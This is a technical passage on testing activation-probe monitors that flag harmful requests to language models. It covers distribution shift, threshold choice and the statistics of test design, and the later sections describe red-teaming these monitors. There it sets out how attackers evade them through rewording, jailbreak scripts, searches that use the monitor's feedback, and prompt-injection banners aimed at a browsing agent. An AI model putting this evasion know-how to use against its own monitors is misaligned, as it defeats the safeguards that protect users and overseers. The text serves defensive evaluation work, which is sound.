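Editing the prompts shows more directly what a probe relies on. Before doing this, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *False Sense of Security* that their probes failed on new sources. They trained each probe on the everyday instructions in Alpaca and one of two collections of harmful questions. On new prompts from the same two sources, accuracy was at least 98.8%. On HarmBench and AdvBench, the probes caught between 0% and 43.4% of harmful prompts, depending on the model and training data.

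Those are rates at a single threshold, so a lower threshold might have caught more. Lowering it would gain little in the worst case, a probe on Gemma 3 27B that caught none of the HarmBench prompts while flagging about 10% of the harmless instructions in Dolly, another dataset. Any stricter threshold would also catch none, so no threshold can give this probe useful detection at a false positive rate of 10% or less on Dolly.

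For the main experiment, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The cleaned prompts are harmless, so a good probe should let them through. GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts. The table gives accuracy for probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca.

| Model | Original prompts | Cleaned prompts | Cleaned and paraphrased |
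|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The Llama probe's accuracy on cleaned prompts was 20.6%, so it still flagged 79.4% of them. (One caption in the paper says that accuracy stays high on cleaned prompts, which contradicts the paper's numbers.) Paraphrasing removed most of these false alarms, so the probes had evidently learned the typical phrasing of harmful requests. They had also learned trigger words, since they flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, such as one about killing a Python process.

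This is the clearest evidence of a learned shortcut, because the probe's verdict changed with the phrasing even though the content stayed harmless. However, GPT-4o was told to choose replacements that look or sound like the dangerous words, which can produce odd sentences, and a probe may react to the oddness. Paraphrasing the harmful originals in the same way would be a useful check. If the probe then missed them, it would be relying almost entirely on phrasing.

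Wang and colleagues also found that a classifier based on counts of words and short phrases mostly exceeded 95% accuracy on familiar data, so the probes could do well there without learning anything deeper. Even activations from a model's first layer, which does very little processing, were enough for 94% to 98% accuracy.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the models could recognise harm by asking three of them directly whether prompts were safe. The models were right 96.5% to 100% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness but the probes fail to use that understanding. The probes' failures on these prompts are therefore unlikely to come from a limit in the models' representations. But word counts are nearly enough to separate the safe prompts from the harmful ones, so the high scores don't establish that the models could sort harder prompts.

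### Pairs on the same topic

Schwarz tested his probes on 70 pairs of requests, each with a harmful and a harmless request about the same topic. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled each one. The probes' AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. At their original thresholds, the probes flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless requests across the five models. AUROC also fell for every model on three further sets with 380 pairs in total.

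The probes still ranked most pairs correctly. On Llama, the harmful request scored higher than its own partner in 58 of 70 pairs, or 83%, although its AUROC was only 0.701. The two figures can differ because AUROC also compares requests from different pairs. Suppose each score is the sum of a part that both requests in a pair share, such as their topic, a part that depends on harm, and noise. Comparing the two requests in a pair cancels the shared part. If the shared part and the noise follow normal distributions, the shared part's share of the variation in scores among harmful requests is

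1 − (Φ⁻¹(AUROC) / Φ⁻¹(share of pairs ranked correctly))²

That gives about 69% for Llama and 46% for Qwen2.5 32B, the model with the highest AUROC. The scores therefore depend heavily on a request's topic. A threshold low enough to catch harmful requests on mild-sounding topics will also flag harmless requests on alarming-sounding topics.

Schwarz tried three other kinds of classifier on the same activations and training data, again with thresholds from the broad data. These classifiers made the opposite error, flagging at most 21.4% of the harmless requests but catching only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

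More varied training data, together with other changes, helped much more. He fitted two further methods to a collection of about 3,000 requests from 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories, without using any of the pairs. Their AUROC on the 70 pairs was 0.943 to 0.974 across three models. With thresholds set on the same collection, they caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests and flagged 13% to 26% of the harmless ones. On the other sets of pairs, they caught as few as 56% of the harmful requests. These methods also differed from the original probes in how they formatted the prompts and combined the tokens, so the gain can't be credited to the data alone.

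The matched pairs thus reveal both a misplaced threshold and a probe that relies too much on topic. They don't reveal a limit of the representation in the three models that Schwarz tested further, because probes trained on the 70 pairs also worked on two of the other sets, with AUROCs of 0.930 to 0.982. Part of that success could come from differences in wording within the pairs that reveal the label. A language model used to check the pairs rated the topic as matched in 92.9% of cases, but the form of the request as matched in only 72.1%.

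### Thresholds from another dataset

Schwarz's original probes flagged at most 1.2% of the safe XSTest prompts, while Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80%. Different thresholds probably explain much of the disagreement. Schwarz set his threshold so that about 95% of a sample of AdvBench requests scored above it. Those requests are blunt and score very high, so the threshold was high too. Wang and colleagues' threshold lies between the harmful and harmless training examples. A safe prompt with an alarming word could easily score above their threshold but below Schwarz's. The two studies also used different models, layers and readouts, so this explanation remains a guess.

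*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* tests the effect of the threshold more directly. Its probes were trained on XSTest, where alarming words occur in both classes, and had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931 on kinds of XSTest prompt absent from training. The best text-only classifier had an AUROC of 0.728. The probes then scored prompts from a second benchmark, OR-Bench, which contains 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 benign prompts that sound harmful.

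At a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts, which they scored lower. At their default threshold, they caught 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts but also flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful. They flagged no more than 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, so a test with only ordinary requests would have missed these false positives.

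The old threshold was misplaced on OR-Bench, but a new one would not be enough because the ranking had also become worse. AUROC was 0.669 to 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text-only classifier. If scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold that catches 90% of the toxic prompts would flag between 45% and 75% of the benign ones. The study doesn't refit probes on OR-Bench, so it is unclear whether the rest of the loss comes from a shortcut or from a limit of the representation. Some of the apparent errors may also be mistakes in the labels, which come from OR-Bench's own moderation process.

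A threshold's false positive rate can change even between two collections of ordinary traffic. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) uses the term "calibration transfer" for a threshold's ability to keep its intended false positive rate when the harmless data change. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* reports results on WildChat and LMSYS-Chat, two sets of real chatbot conversations. Thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless WildChat messages flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of LMSYS-Chat messages.

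Getting back to 1% on LMSYS-Chat required stricter thresholds, which increased misses. Of the 344 requests used to count misses, an attention probe missed 259 with the WildChat threshold and 328 with the LMSYS-Chat threshold.

### Training data that breaks the shortcut

None of Fomin's seven remedies added prompts. Six reweighted the existing prompts or changed the features or the training method, and the seventh set features to zero. If harm and phrasing go together throughout the training data, such changes give the probe little basis for telling them apart. New examples give it that basis if they pair harmful requests with phrasing typical of harmless ones, or the reverse.

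*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examines probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested or is in real use. When real-use prompts were written in the format of a benchmark, ordinary probes classified more than 94% of them as tests, at every layer examined. Probes learned to distinguish the two contexts, also at every layer, when their training pairs varied format separately from context. The ordinary probes had therefore relied on format, even though the activations contained the information needed to tell the contexts apart.

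*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports a similar result for probes that distinguish true from false statements. In much of the usual training data, the true answer also complies with the request. On a test that reversed this relationship, some probes that had previously done well performed worse than chance. A probe trained on data that separated truth from compliance did much better.

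In both cases, the researchers knew which shortcut to break. Someone building a monitor for harmful requests may have to break many at once, including some that nobody has noticed.

### Asking the model to classify the request

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, changed the activations instead of the training data. After the user's message, they added a 29-token instruction to classify the input as malicious or benign, and the probe read the activation at the instruction's last token. The system then discarded the instruction, so the model's answer to the user stayed the same. This adds little computation because the model reuses what it already computed for the user's message.

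They tested this under LODO on 13 datasets, nine of which contain malicious prompts, and compared those prompts with one shared set of harmless ones. To learn which part of the instruction mattered, they also tried an unrelated fact, a request to read the message carefully, and an instruction to classify the input as A or B with no explanation of the labels. The table shows the average change in AUROC, in points.

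| Text added after the message | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 4 12B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated fact | −0.14 | +1.29 | +0.07 |
| Request to read carefully | −0.44 | +0.61 | +0.76 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.61 | +2.71 | +1.18 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +3.23 | +0.59 |

Classification instructions helped on Llama and Gemma, and meaningless labels worked almost as well as real ones. The gains were largest where the probe had been weakest, as on HarmBench, where Llama's AUROC rose from 0.809 to 0.911. Qwen gained little, perhaps because its average AUROC was already 0.942. The Qwen model also ran in a mode that reasons before answering and the Llama model didn't, which confounds the comparison between them.

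The labels mattered more at a strict threshold. At a 1% false positive rate, the malicious-or-benign instruction raised average detection from 31% to 51% on Llama, from 18% to 42% on Gemma and from 30% to 35% on Qwen. The A-or-B instruction lowered detection on Llama by 8.4 points, although it raised AUROC by 3.61.

For readouts that use every token, the gain is less clearly due to the instruction to classify, because adding an unrelated fact also produced much of it. With an attention readout on Llama, AUROC was 0.928 with no added text, 0.944 with the unrelated fact and 0.953 with the malicious-or-benign instruction. With a maximum readout on Gemma, the figures were 0.908, 0.953 and 0.954.

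David and Fomin propose an explanation based on Gemma. With nothing added to the prompts, the directions that separate malicious from harmless prompts were nearly unrelated across datasets, with an average cosine similarity of 0.18. Adding a classification instruction raised the similarity to 0.90, which could let a direction computed from some datasets work on others. But this doesn't explain the result on Llama, where the directions already transferred well without any addition and the instruction still produced the largest gain.

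The method improves the representation at the token the probe reads. Part of the loss on new datasets therefore seems to come from the activations the model produces by default, and better training data for the probe might not remove it. A short instruction was enough to change these activations, so this limit isn't fixed in the model. The tests cover only single chat messages, so we don't know whether the same instruction would help with long files, conversations or agent transcripts.

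## How to design and read a distribution-shift test

Some of the results in the last three sections are hard to interpret because of how the researchers set up their tests. Balani and Panda's easy and hard conditions used different layers as well as different prompts, and Kramár and colleagues had only 61 harmless conversations for measuring false alarms. A developer can avoid most problems like these by planning the test before running the monitor.

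### Fix the source first

The plan should describe the source precisely enough for someone else to draw a new sample from it. For example, "requests in Swahili of up to 200 tokens that users sent in August, without duplicates" is precise enough, but "Swahili" is too vague. The plan should also state the monitor's version, its threshold and the number of inputs to test.

If the developer picks a source after looking at the scores, chance will distort the result. Suppose a monitor misses exactly 10% of harmful requests in each of 20 languages, and the developer tests 100 requests per language. By luck alone, the worst language will typically have a measured miss rate of about 16%. Testing many languages is still a good way to find possible weak spots, but the developer then needs new requests in the language that looked worst to measure its real miss rate.

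A test set also loses its value once developers have retrained the monitor to fix its errors on that set. They need a fresh sample from the same source to check whether the retraining worked.

### Change one property, then combine them

Long Swahili documents differ from short English requests in both length and language, so if a monitor fails on them, we can't tell which difference caused the failure. The test should also include long English inputs and short Swahili ones.

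Suppose that scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The deployed threshold flags 1% of short benign English requests and misses 2% of the harmful ones. Greater length lowers harmful scores by 1 but doesn't change benign scores, which is an effect dilution might have. Swahili lowers all scores by 1.

| Source | Harmful inputs missed | Benign inputs flagged | AUROC | Missed after resetting the threshold to a 1% FPR |
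|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short English | 2% | 1% | 0.999 | 2% |
| Long English | 15% | 1% | 0.992 | 15% |
| Short Swahili | 15% | 0.04% | 0.999 | 2% |
| Long Swahili | 48% | 0.04% | 0.992 | 15% |

Length and language each add about 13 percentage points to the miss rate, so a developer who tested them separately might expect about 27% for long Swahili inputs. The actual rate is 48%, even though the two effects on the scores are additive. Without either shift, most harmful inputs score well above the threshold, so many fall below it only when both shifts lower their scores.

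The error rates at the deployed threshold come first because they describe how the monitor will perform in use. The false positive rate of 0.04% in Swahili is a sign that all the scores have fallen, not that the monitor has improved. AUROC then shows whether the monitor still ranks harmful inputs above benign ones, and the last column shows how much a new threshold would help. A new threshold completely repairs the loss from Swahili but does nothing for the loss from length.

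The final step is to refit the probe on labelled examples from each source and test it on others. Refitting may help where a new threshold doesn't, as it did when Kramár and colleagues added long inputs to their training data.

### Harmless inputs need the same property

A monitor that flags everything in Swahili would get a perfect score on a test that contained only harmful Swahili inputs. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) shows how much the choice of harmless inputs can affect a test's result. The paper studies Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that can operate a web browser from screenshots. Web pages can contain planted instructions that hijack such an agent, and a probe on the model's activations might detect these instructions before the agent acts.

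The researchers replayed 80 recorded browsing tasks and kept 20 of them for testing. In one step of each task, they added a banner with a malicious instruction to the screenshot. A linear probe separated these steps from unmodified ones with an AUROC of 0.998. But the probe might have learned only to detect banners, since only the malicious steps had an added one. So they put other banners in the same place on the same screenshots, with the same font and colour, and scored them with the same probe.

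| Content of the banner | AUROC, this banner against unmodified steps | AUROC, malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Gibberish of the same length | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe reacts to gibberish as strongly as to a malicious instruction, so it seems to detect mainly whether a banner contains text. It may also respond to some of the meaning, since it scored the malicious banner above the harmless instruction in 18 of 20 tasks, but those tasks used only five different harmless instructions.

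An earlier control had wrongly suggested that the probe was a good detector of malicious content. It used a harmless banner that also differed from the malicious one in colour, length and tone, and the probe barely reacted to it (0.537 against unmodified steps). Harmless inputs therefore need to match the harmful ones as closely as possible in everything except the harm.

A simpler check worked for malicious instructions in the page's text or in a tool's output. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on only four numbers, including the step's position and how much longer the prompt was than its unmodified version. Its AUROC was 1.000 for both kinds of instruction, while the probe reached 0.705 and 0.771. Inserted text always makes a prompt longer, so a classifier could solve the test without reading the text. This classifier is useful for checking the test but couldn't serve as a monitor,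 because a real service has no unmodified prompt to compare with.

The researchers fixed the probe and five acceptance criteria before training on real data, but designed the matched banners and the four-number classifier after seeing the 0.998 result. They therefore call these findings exploratory. In their view, the results support the claim that "the probe distinguishes clean from this attack surface on this split", but not that it detects malicious content.

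### Check the labels again

Translating, padding or rewriting a request can change whether it is harmful. Suppose 10% of the translated harmful requests have lost their harmful content, and the monitor correctly lets them through. If it misses 5% of the rest, the measured miss rate is

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14.5%

which is nearly three times the true rate. Padding can cause the opposite problem, for example if the code repository that a developer adds to a harmless question contains working malware.

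People who read the language well should label a random sample of the altered inputs without seeing the original labels or the monitor's scores. If they find no errors in 100 inputs, the true error rate is probably below 3%, because a 3% rate would produce no errors only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). That is precise enough to measure a miss rate of 20%, but not to confirm one of 1%.

### When 10,000 prompts amount to five observations

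Suppose a developer tests 2,000 harmful prompts from each of five datasets, and the monitor misses 4%, 8%, 12%, 20% and 36% of them. The average miss rate is 16%. If the 10,000 prompts were independent draws from a single source, the 95% confidence interval would run from 15.3% to 16.7%.

But prompts from the same dataset resemble each other, and the monitor's miss rate clearly depends on the dataset, so the developer has only five observations to support a claim about datasets of this kind. Their standard deviation is 12.6 points, so the standard error of the average is 12.6/√5, or about 5.7 points. With five observations, the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on each side of the average, from 0.3% to 31.7%. The same method gives an upper limit of about 54% for the miss rate on a single new dataset. These limits are rough because the method assumes a normal distribution and the five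 values are skewed.

If K is the number of datasets and n the number of prompts in each, the standard error of the average follows from

SE² = τ²/K + v/(Kn)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true miss rate across datasets, and v is the average variance of a single prompt's result within a dataset. Adding prompts to the same datasets reduces only the second term, which is already tiny in this example. If the developer took the 10,000 prompts from 20 datasets with a similar spread, the interval would shrink from about ±16 points to about ±6.

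The narrow interval is correct for an operator who will only receive prompts from these five sources in these proportions. For new sources, even the wide interval may be too narrow, since results varied about twice as much between datasets in the largest leave-one-dataset-out test.

The same reasoning applies to languages and to agent tasks. Li and colleagues computed intervals by resampling whole tasks, because the roughly 200 unmodified steps in their test came from only 20 tasks. For the comparison between malicious and gibberish banners, the interval ran from 0.327 to 0.647. The test found no evidence that the probe can distinguish the two, but it was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

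Comparing two monitors is easier, because both can score the same datasets. The developer can subtract one monitor's miss rate from the other's on each dataset and base the interval on those differences. If one monitor's miss rate is 3 or 4 points lower on every dataset, the comparison is fairly precise even though both miss rates vary widely across datasets.

### Random seeds and rounding

Two probes with the same design and training data can differ, because training often starts from random weights and processes the examples in random order. This randomness hardly matters for a standard regularised logistic regression, which has a single best solution, but attention probes and small neural networks can end up with different weights each time. If the miss rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two equally good designs, each trained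 once, has a standard deviation of 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points. A 2-point advantage in such a comparison is very weak evidence that one design is better, so developers should train every design several times and report the spread.

Even a finished probe can classify the same input differently from one run to the next. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 is 100 when added from left to right, but 101 when the two small numbers are added first. Servers process requests in batches, and batch size can change the order of additions inside the model.

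In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes on activations from three open models to classify film reviews and detect spam messages, then reran the models with other batch sizes and number formats to measure how often the probes' verdicts changed. When probes read the last token of the prompt, 0.076% of their verdicts changed. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size didn't alter any of 201,960 verdicts.

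Probes that read generated text were less stable. At the twentieth generated token, 2.76% of verdicts changed. Rounding sometimes led the model to choose a different word, which changed the rest of the text. Where the generated tokens matched, 0.15% of verdicts changed, compared with 12.9% where they didn't. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed most of this instability. Accuracy moved by only 0.31 points on average, because about as many verdicts changed in one direction as in the other (6,671 and 6,813).

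To compare two monitors of generated text, developers should save the text once and run both monitors on that copy. They should also report the batch size and number format. Gemma 3 4B produced invalid activations in a 16-bit format that worked for the other two models.

For monitors that read only the user's input, the effect of rounding looks negligible compared with the differences between datasets. Rounding may matter more for safety monitors. Khatri notes that they work at low false positive rates on harder inputs, so they probably have more cases close to the threshold. The study used batches of at most 16 requests and didn't measure variation between random seeds.

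### Compare monitors at the same false positive rate

In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) treated a model's own refusals as a detector. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many benign prompts as the model refused, then counted the harmful prompts it caught. This kept a monitor from looking better just because it flagged more prompts.

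Researchers tested 38 activation-based monitors on 15 open models, using 2,248 reworded requests. The harmful requests used slang, included a persuasive justification or were placed inside a jailbreak script. The harmless requests also used jailbreak scripts or contained an alarming word, as in a request for synonyms of "happy" to "murder" in an essay. The researchers didn't tune the prompts against the monitors, so the misses are distribution-shift failures.

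Every activation-based monitor had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on new prompts from the training sources. The table gives median results on the reworded requests. The models refused 4.5% of the benign reworded requests.

| Detector | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Latent Guard, last token of the request | 23% |
| Linear probe, last token of the request | 31.5% |
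| Text classifier with the same training examples as the linear probe | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model | 39.5% |
| Latent Guard, last token before the reply | 44% |

Latent Guard, a published monitor, compares a prompt's activations with the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. It performs best at the last token before the reply, but the activations there may already encode whether the model will refuse or answer, so the monitor's score may reflect that rather than whether the prompt is harmful.

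To test this, Mishra and colleagues looked at pairs of models, A and B, and kept only the prompts that one refused and the other answered. Write π(A,B) for the AUROC with which the monitor on A predicts A's refusals on these prompts, and π(B,A) for the same figure with the models swapped. If the score depended only on the prompt, it would be the same for both models, and

π(A,B) + π(B,A) − 1

would be exactly 0, because every prompt that A refuses is one that B answers. On a separate set of prompts, the median was 0.04 at the last token of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. The later score therefore depends much more on what the particular model is about to do.

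Such a monitor adds less protection than you would expect from its 44%, because it can't catch a harmful request that the model is fully willing to answer. It flagged 94% of the harmful requests that the models refused and only 18% of those counted as answered. The researchers identified refusals by searching for standard phrases, so many of the replies counted as answers were harmless. In an audit of 135 harmful requests counted as answered, only 13 of the replies gave harmful help.

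The comparison also depends on which benign prompts set the threshold. With all 536, the linear probe's detection rate for harmful requests was 2 percentage points lower than that of refusals in the median model. With only the 236 alarming-sounding prompts, it was 47 points higher, but the probe also flagged 59% of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts, while the models refused 4%. An operator should therefore match false positive rates on benign inputs like those the service receives, and report results separately for each kind of benign input. The number of benign inputs also matters. Each threshold here is based on about 24 flagged prompts, so the underlying false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 6.6%.

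### Review some of the traffic the monitor lets through

A service that already has users can supply its own test data. People can find the monitor's false positives by reviewing its alarms, but to estimate what it misses, they also have to review a random sample of the inputs it didn't flag.

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests in a week. The monitor flags 10,000, and reviewers find that 300 of those are harmful. They also review a random 5,000 of the 990,000 unflagged requests and find two harmful ones. The estimated number of misses is

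990,000 × 2/5,000 = 396

and the estimated false negative rate is 396/(396 + 300), or 57%.

Two cases are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval for the number of misses runs from about 48 to 1,430, which puts the false negative rate between 14% and 83%. If the reviewers checked 50,000 requests and found 20 harmful ones, the range would narrow to 45–67%. Finding no harmful requests in 5,000 would still be compatible with about 590 misses.

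Reviewers can often learn more from the same amount of work by checking more of the requests that score just below the threshold, where harmful requests are probably more common. If they check one in five of those requests and one in 500 of the others, each harmful request they find counts as five in the first group and as 500 in the second. They can't skip the low scores, because some failures, such as a harmful request diluted in a long file, score very low. Rare sources also need their own sampling rate, since a language that makes up 0.1% of the traffic would contribute only about five requests to a random sample of 5,000.

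Reviewers' mistakes matter a lot when harmful requests are this rare. If they wrongly label one in 1,000 harmless requests as harmful, a sample of 5,000 will contain about five false cases, more than the two real ones. A second person should therefore check every apparent miss.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI sends a second-stage reviewer a random 5% of the agent activity that its probes don't flag. OpenAI does this because it is still evaluating whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026).

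Live traffic includes people who reword a refused request until it gets through, so a miss rate measured on live traffic combines distribution-shift and adversarial failures. Counting only the first request in each conversation would bring the measurement closer to one of distribution shift alone, though the sample would still include people who start a new conversation after each refusal.

### What a good result supports

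A good result supports a statement about the expected error on one source, such as "at its current threshold, this monitor misses 5% to 9% of harmful Swahili requests like the ones users sent in August". Developers need a new test if the model, the probe, the threshold or the traffic changes.

The claim also has to match what the test measured. According to Gao, a high AUROC on held-out data shows only that a probe can read the property from the activations. To claim that the activations improve prediction, a developer has to beat a classifier that sees the same information as text. To claim that the probe works as an alarm, a developer also needs a threshold fixed in advance, the false positive rate it actually produced, enough harmful cases, and evidence that the threshold carries over to the new data. None of Gao's four experiments met all the requirements for that last claim.

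A low miss rate on requests from a fixed source doesn't support any claim about an attacker, who can search for requests the monitor misses. Testing more requests from ordinary users probably won't show how hard that search would be.

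## Failures under deliberate search, and how to test for them

Developers can find out how hard a monitor is to get past by red teaming it, which means having people or models try to get past it. They can use their own staff, paid outsiders or another language model. The result applies only to the attackers who took part. A finding that nobody got past the monitor could come from one person who knew nothing about it and tried for an afternoon, or from experts who had a copy of it and tried for a year.

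### What an adversarial claim has to state

Anyone making a claim about attacks needs to state what the attacker knows and may change, how large the search budget is, and what counts as success. The attacker's knowledge of the monitor falls into roughly four levels.

| What the attacker knows | Where this is realistic |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The operator records alarms silently and does nothing that users can see |
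| The monitor's verdicts | The service refuses flagged requests |
| Its scores | The service displays a risk score, or an insider leaks the scores |
| Its weights | The developer has published both the model and the probe |

Each level of access gives an attacker more information to guide the search. A monitor that withstands attackers who see its scores should also withstand equally skilled attackers who see only its verdicts, but the reverse doesn't follow.

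*Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev et al., 2026) calls an attack adaptive only if the attacker used the output of the monitor, or of a similar one, to create or select it. By this definition, someone who keeps rewording a request because the model refuses it is not adapting to the monitor. The definition makes sense for the paper's monitor, which never reveals its verdicts, but not for one that blocks flagged requests.

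Their defence depends on limiting what the attacker knows. They fine-tune the model so that its activations move towards a secret, randomly chosen direction whenever it gives a harmful answer, and the monitor measures how close the activations are to that direction. The attacker knows the whole method except the direction, and can build copies that use other directions. At a 1% false positive rate, attacks developed on copies got past every conventional monitor in the comparison at least 79% of the time, and the secret direction cut that rate by more than half. The result doesn't cover attackers who can see the real monitor's verdicts, as they could if the operator started refusing flagged requests.

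The attacker's knowledge of the monitor may also explain less of the 79% than it seems to. One of the conventional monitors, an activation probe, missed between 33% and 86% of harmful answers, depending on the kind of attack, even when the attacks didn't use any monitor. To measure what the attacker gains from adapting, developers need to run the same kind of attack with and without access to the monitor.

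Most tests let the attacker change only the prompt. Some services let customers fine-tune a model, which changes its activations, so a probe that withstands every prompt in a test might still fail on the customer's version. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave the monitor out.

The search budget can be measured in attempts, hours of work or computation, and it should include preparation. When Kramár and colleagues had a language model attack their system, a single attempt succeeded 20% of the time. They then used AlphaEvolve, a program-search system, to improve the attacking model's instructions, and the rate rose to 26%. Each attack still took one attempt, so a budget that counts only attempts per request would leave out the work of improving the instructions.

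A complete claim might read: "Twenty paid testers spent 40 hours each. They could see the monitor's verdicts but not its scores, and could change only the prompt. None of them got a harmful answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's."

### Why silence from the monitor isn't enough

An attack succeeds only if the monitor fails to flag it and the model's output is still harmful. Suppose a search produces 1,000 rewordings of harmful requests. The monitor misses 400, but only 30 of those lead to harmful answers, because the others have lost their original meaning or the model refuses them. The attacker's success rate is 3%, but it would appear to be 40% if we counted every request the monitor missed.

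The two figures were closer together in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), which tests a probe that reads the model's response. On Llama, the probe caught every attack of two fixed types. The researchers then simulated an attacker who could see the probe's scores and choose among 21 candidates. The probe missed 35% of these attacks, and 30% succeeded. On Mistral, the probe caught none of the attacks in the test.

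The Llama probe also stopped every attack of one other type, but it flagged every harmless input of the same form. Red-teaming results therefore need to include the false positive rate on harmless inputs that resemble the attacks.

Studies differ in how harmful an answer must be for an attack to count as successful. Kramár and colleagues gave the original harmful request to a version of Gemini without safety training, and counted an attack as successful only if its answer was at least as harmful as that model's. Cunningham and colleagues scored answers against a list of the key information a harmful answer would contain, and required at least half of an unprotected model's score. An answer with 60% of the unprotected model's detail would succeed by the second standard and probably fail by the first, so the two studies' success rates aren't comparable.

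The amount of detail matters because evading a monitor can make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested two known attacks on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four possible answers each. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly. Its score fell to 32.3% under one attack, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and to 49% under the other. An attacker who evades the monitor this way may receive a harmful answer with many mistakes.

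When a monitor reads the answer as the model writes it, the timing of the alarm also matters. In their tests on stored conversations, Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as stopped if the classifier raises an alarm at any point. They note that this may underestimate the attackers' success, presumably because a user could have read something harmful before the alarm.

A search will also find mistakes in the scoring. In early runs, AlphaEvolve sometimes favoured prompts that crashed the server, because the scoring treated a missing answer as a success. Kramár and colleagues fixed this by counting a missing answer as a failure. Errors by an automated grader are harder to notice. If a grader wrongly labels 1% of harmless answers as harmful, and 400 harmless answers get past the monitor, the test will record about four false successes. A search that uses the grader's verdicts will produce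 more attempts like those four. People can usually check every recorded success, because there are few of them.

### Success as a curve

*IH-Challenge* (2026) illustrates why a single success rate can be hard to interpret. It presents training data meant to make models prioritize trusted instructions over untrusted ones. The researchers had 127 remote workers attack three systems: the original GPT-5-Mini, a version retrained on this data, and the retrained version with a monitor on its output. The workers could refine their attacks as they went.

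| System | Tasks | Average attempts per task | Tasks with a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 33 | 36.2% |
| Retrained version | 265 | 52 | 11.7% |
| Retrained version with monitor | 268 | 43 | 7.1% |

The gain from retraining looks reliable, because attackers made more attempts on the retrained version and still succeeded less often. The gain from the monitor is less certain. Attackers succeeded on 31 tasks without it and 19 with it, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the monitor had no effect. They also made fewer attempts when the monitor was present. A fair comparison would use the attackers' success rate against each system after the same number of attempts.

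Developers can record when each success occurs and plot the share of harmful requests fulfilled against the budget used. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) proposes plotting one such curve for each red teamer, with the budget measured in hours of work. Two hypothetical monitors show what a single point on such a curve can hide.

| Hours per attacker | Requests fulfilled, monitor A | Requests fulfilled, monitor B |
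|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 10 | 15% | 14% |
| 100 | 90% | 20% |

A would do better in a one-hour test, but it gives almost no protection against an attacker who spends 100 hours. B has some weaknesses that are easy to find, but attackers gain little by searching longer. Which monitor is better depends on how long the service's attackers are likely to keep searching.

A curve can also reveal whether attackers learn from their failures. Kramár and colleagues gave an attacking model up to ten turns per request, and told it after each turn whether it had got past the monitor and whether the answer was harmful. They ran this 20 times for each of 100 requests. For comparison, they estimated what the same model would have achieved by repeating its first turn independently. If M of the 20 first turns succeeded, the estimated chance of at least one success in T repetitions is

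1 − (1 − M/20)ᵀ

Averaged over the requests, repetition did better than feedback at every number of turns from two to ten. A version with more extensive feedback did only negligibly better than repetition.

The formula tends to underestimate repetition, which strengthens the finding. A better estimate is the share of all possible selections of T attempts from the 20 that contain at least one success:

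1 − C(20 − M, T) / C(20, T)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With M = 2 and T = 10, the first formula gives 65% and the second 76%. Developers can use the second formula to draw the curve for an attacker who doesn't learn, up to the number of attempts recorded for each request.

The attacking model in the experiment used feedback poorly. A person or a more capable model might use it much better.

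### Reading a null result

Suppose a developer tests the monitor on 300 harmful requests drawn at random from some source, and it catches them all. By the same calculation as for safe agent runs, the miss rate on that source is below about 1% with 95% confidence.

The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier results. A search that learns breaks this assumption. An attacker might spend 300 attempts working out what the monitor reacts to and then succeed on every attempt after that. The first 300 results would look the same as those from a monitor with no weaknesses.

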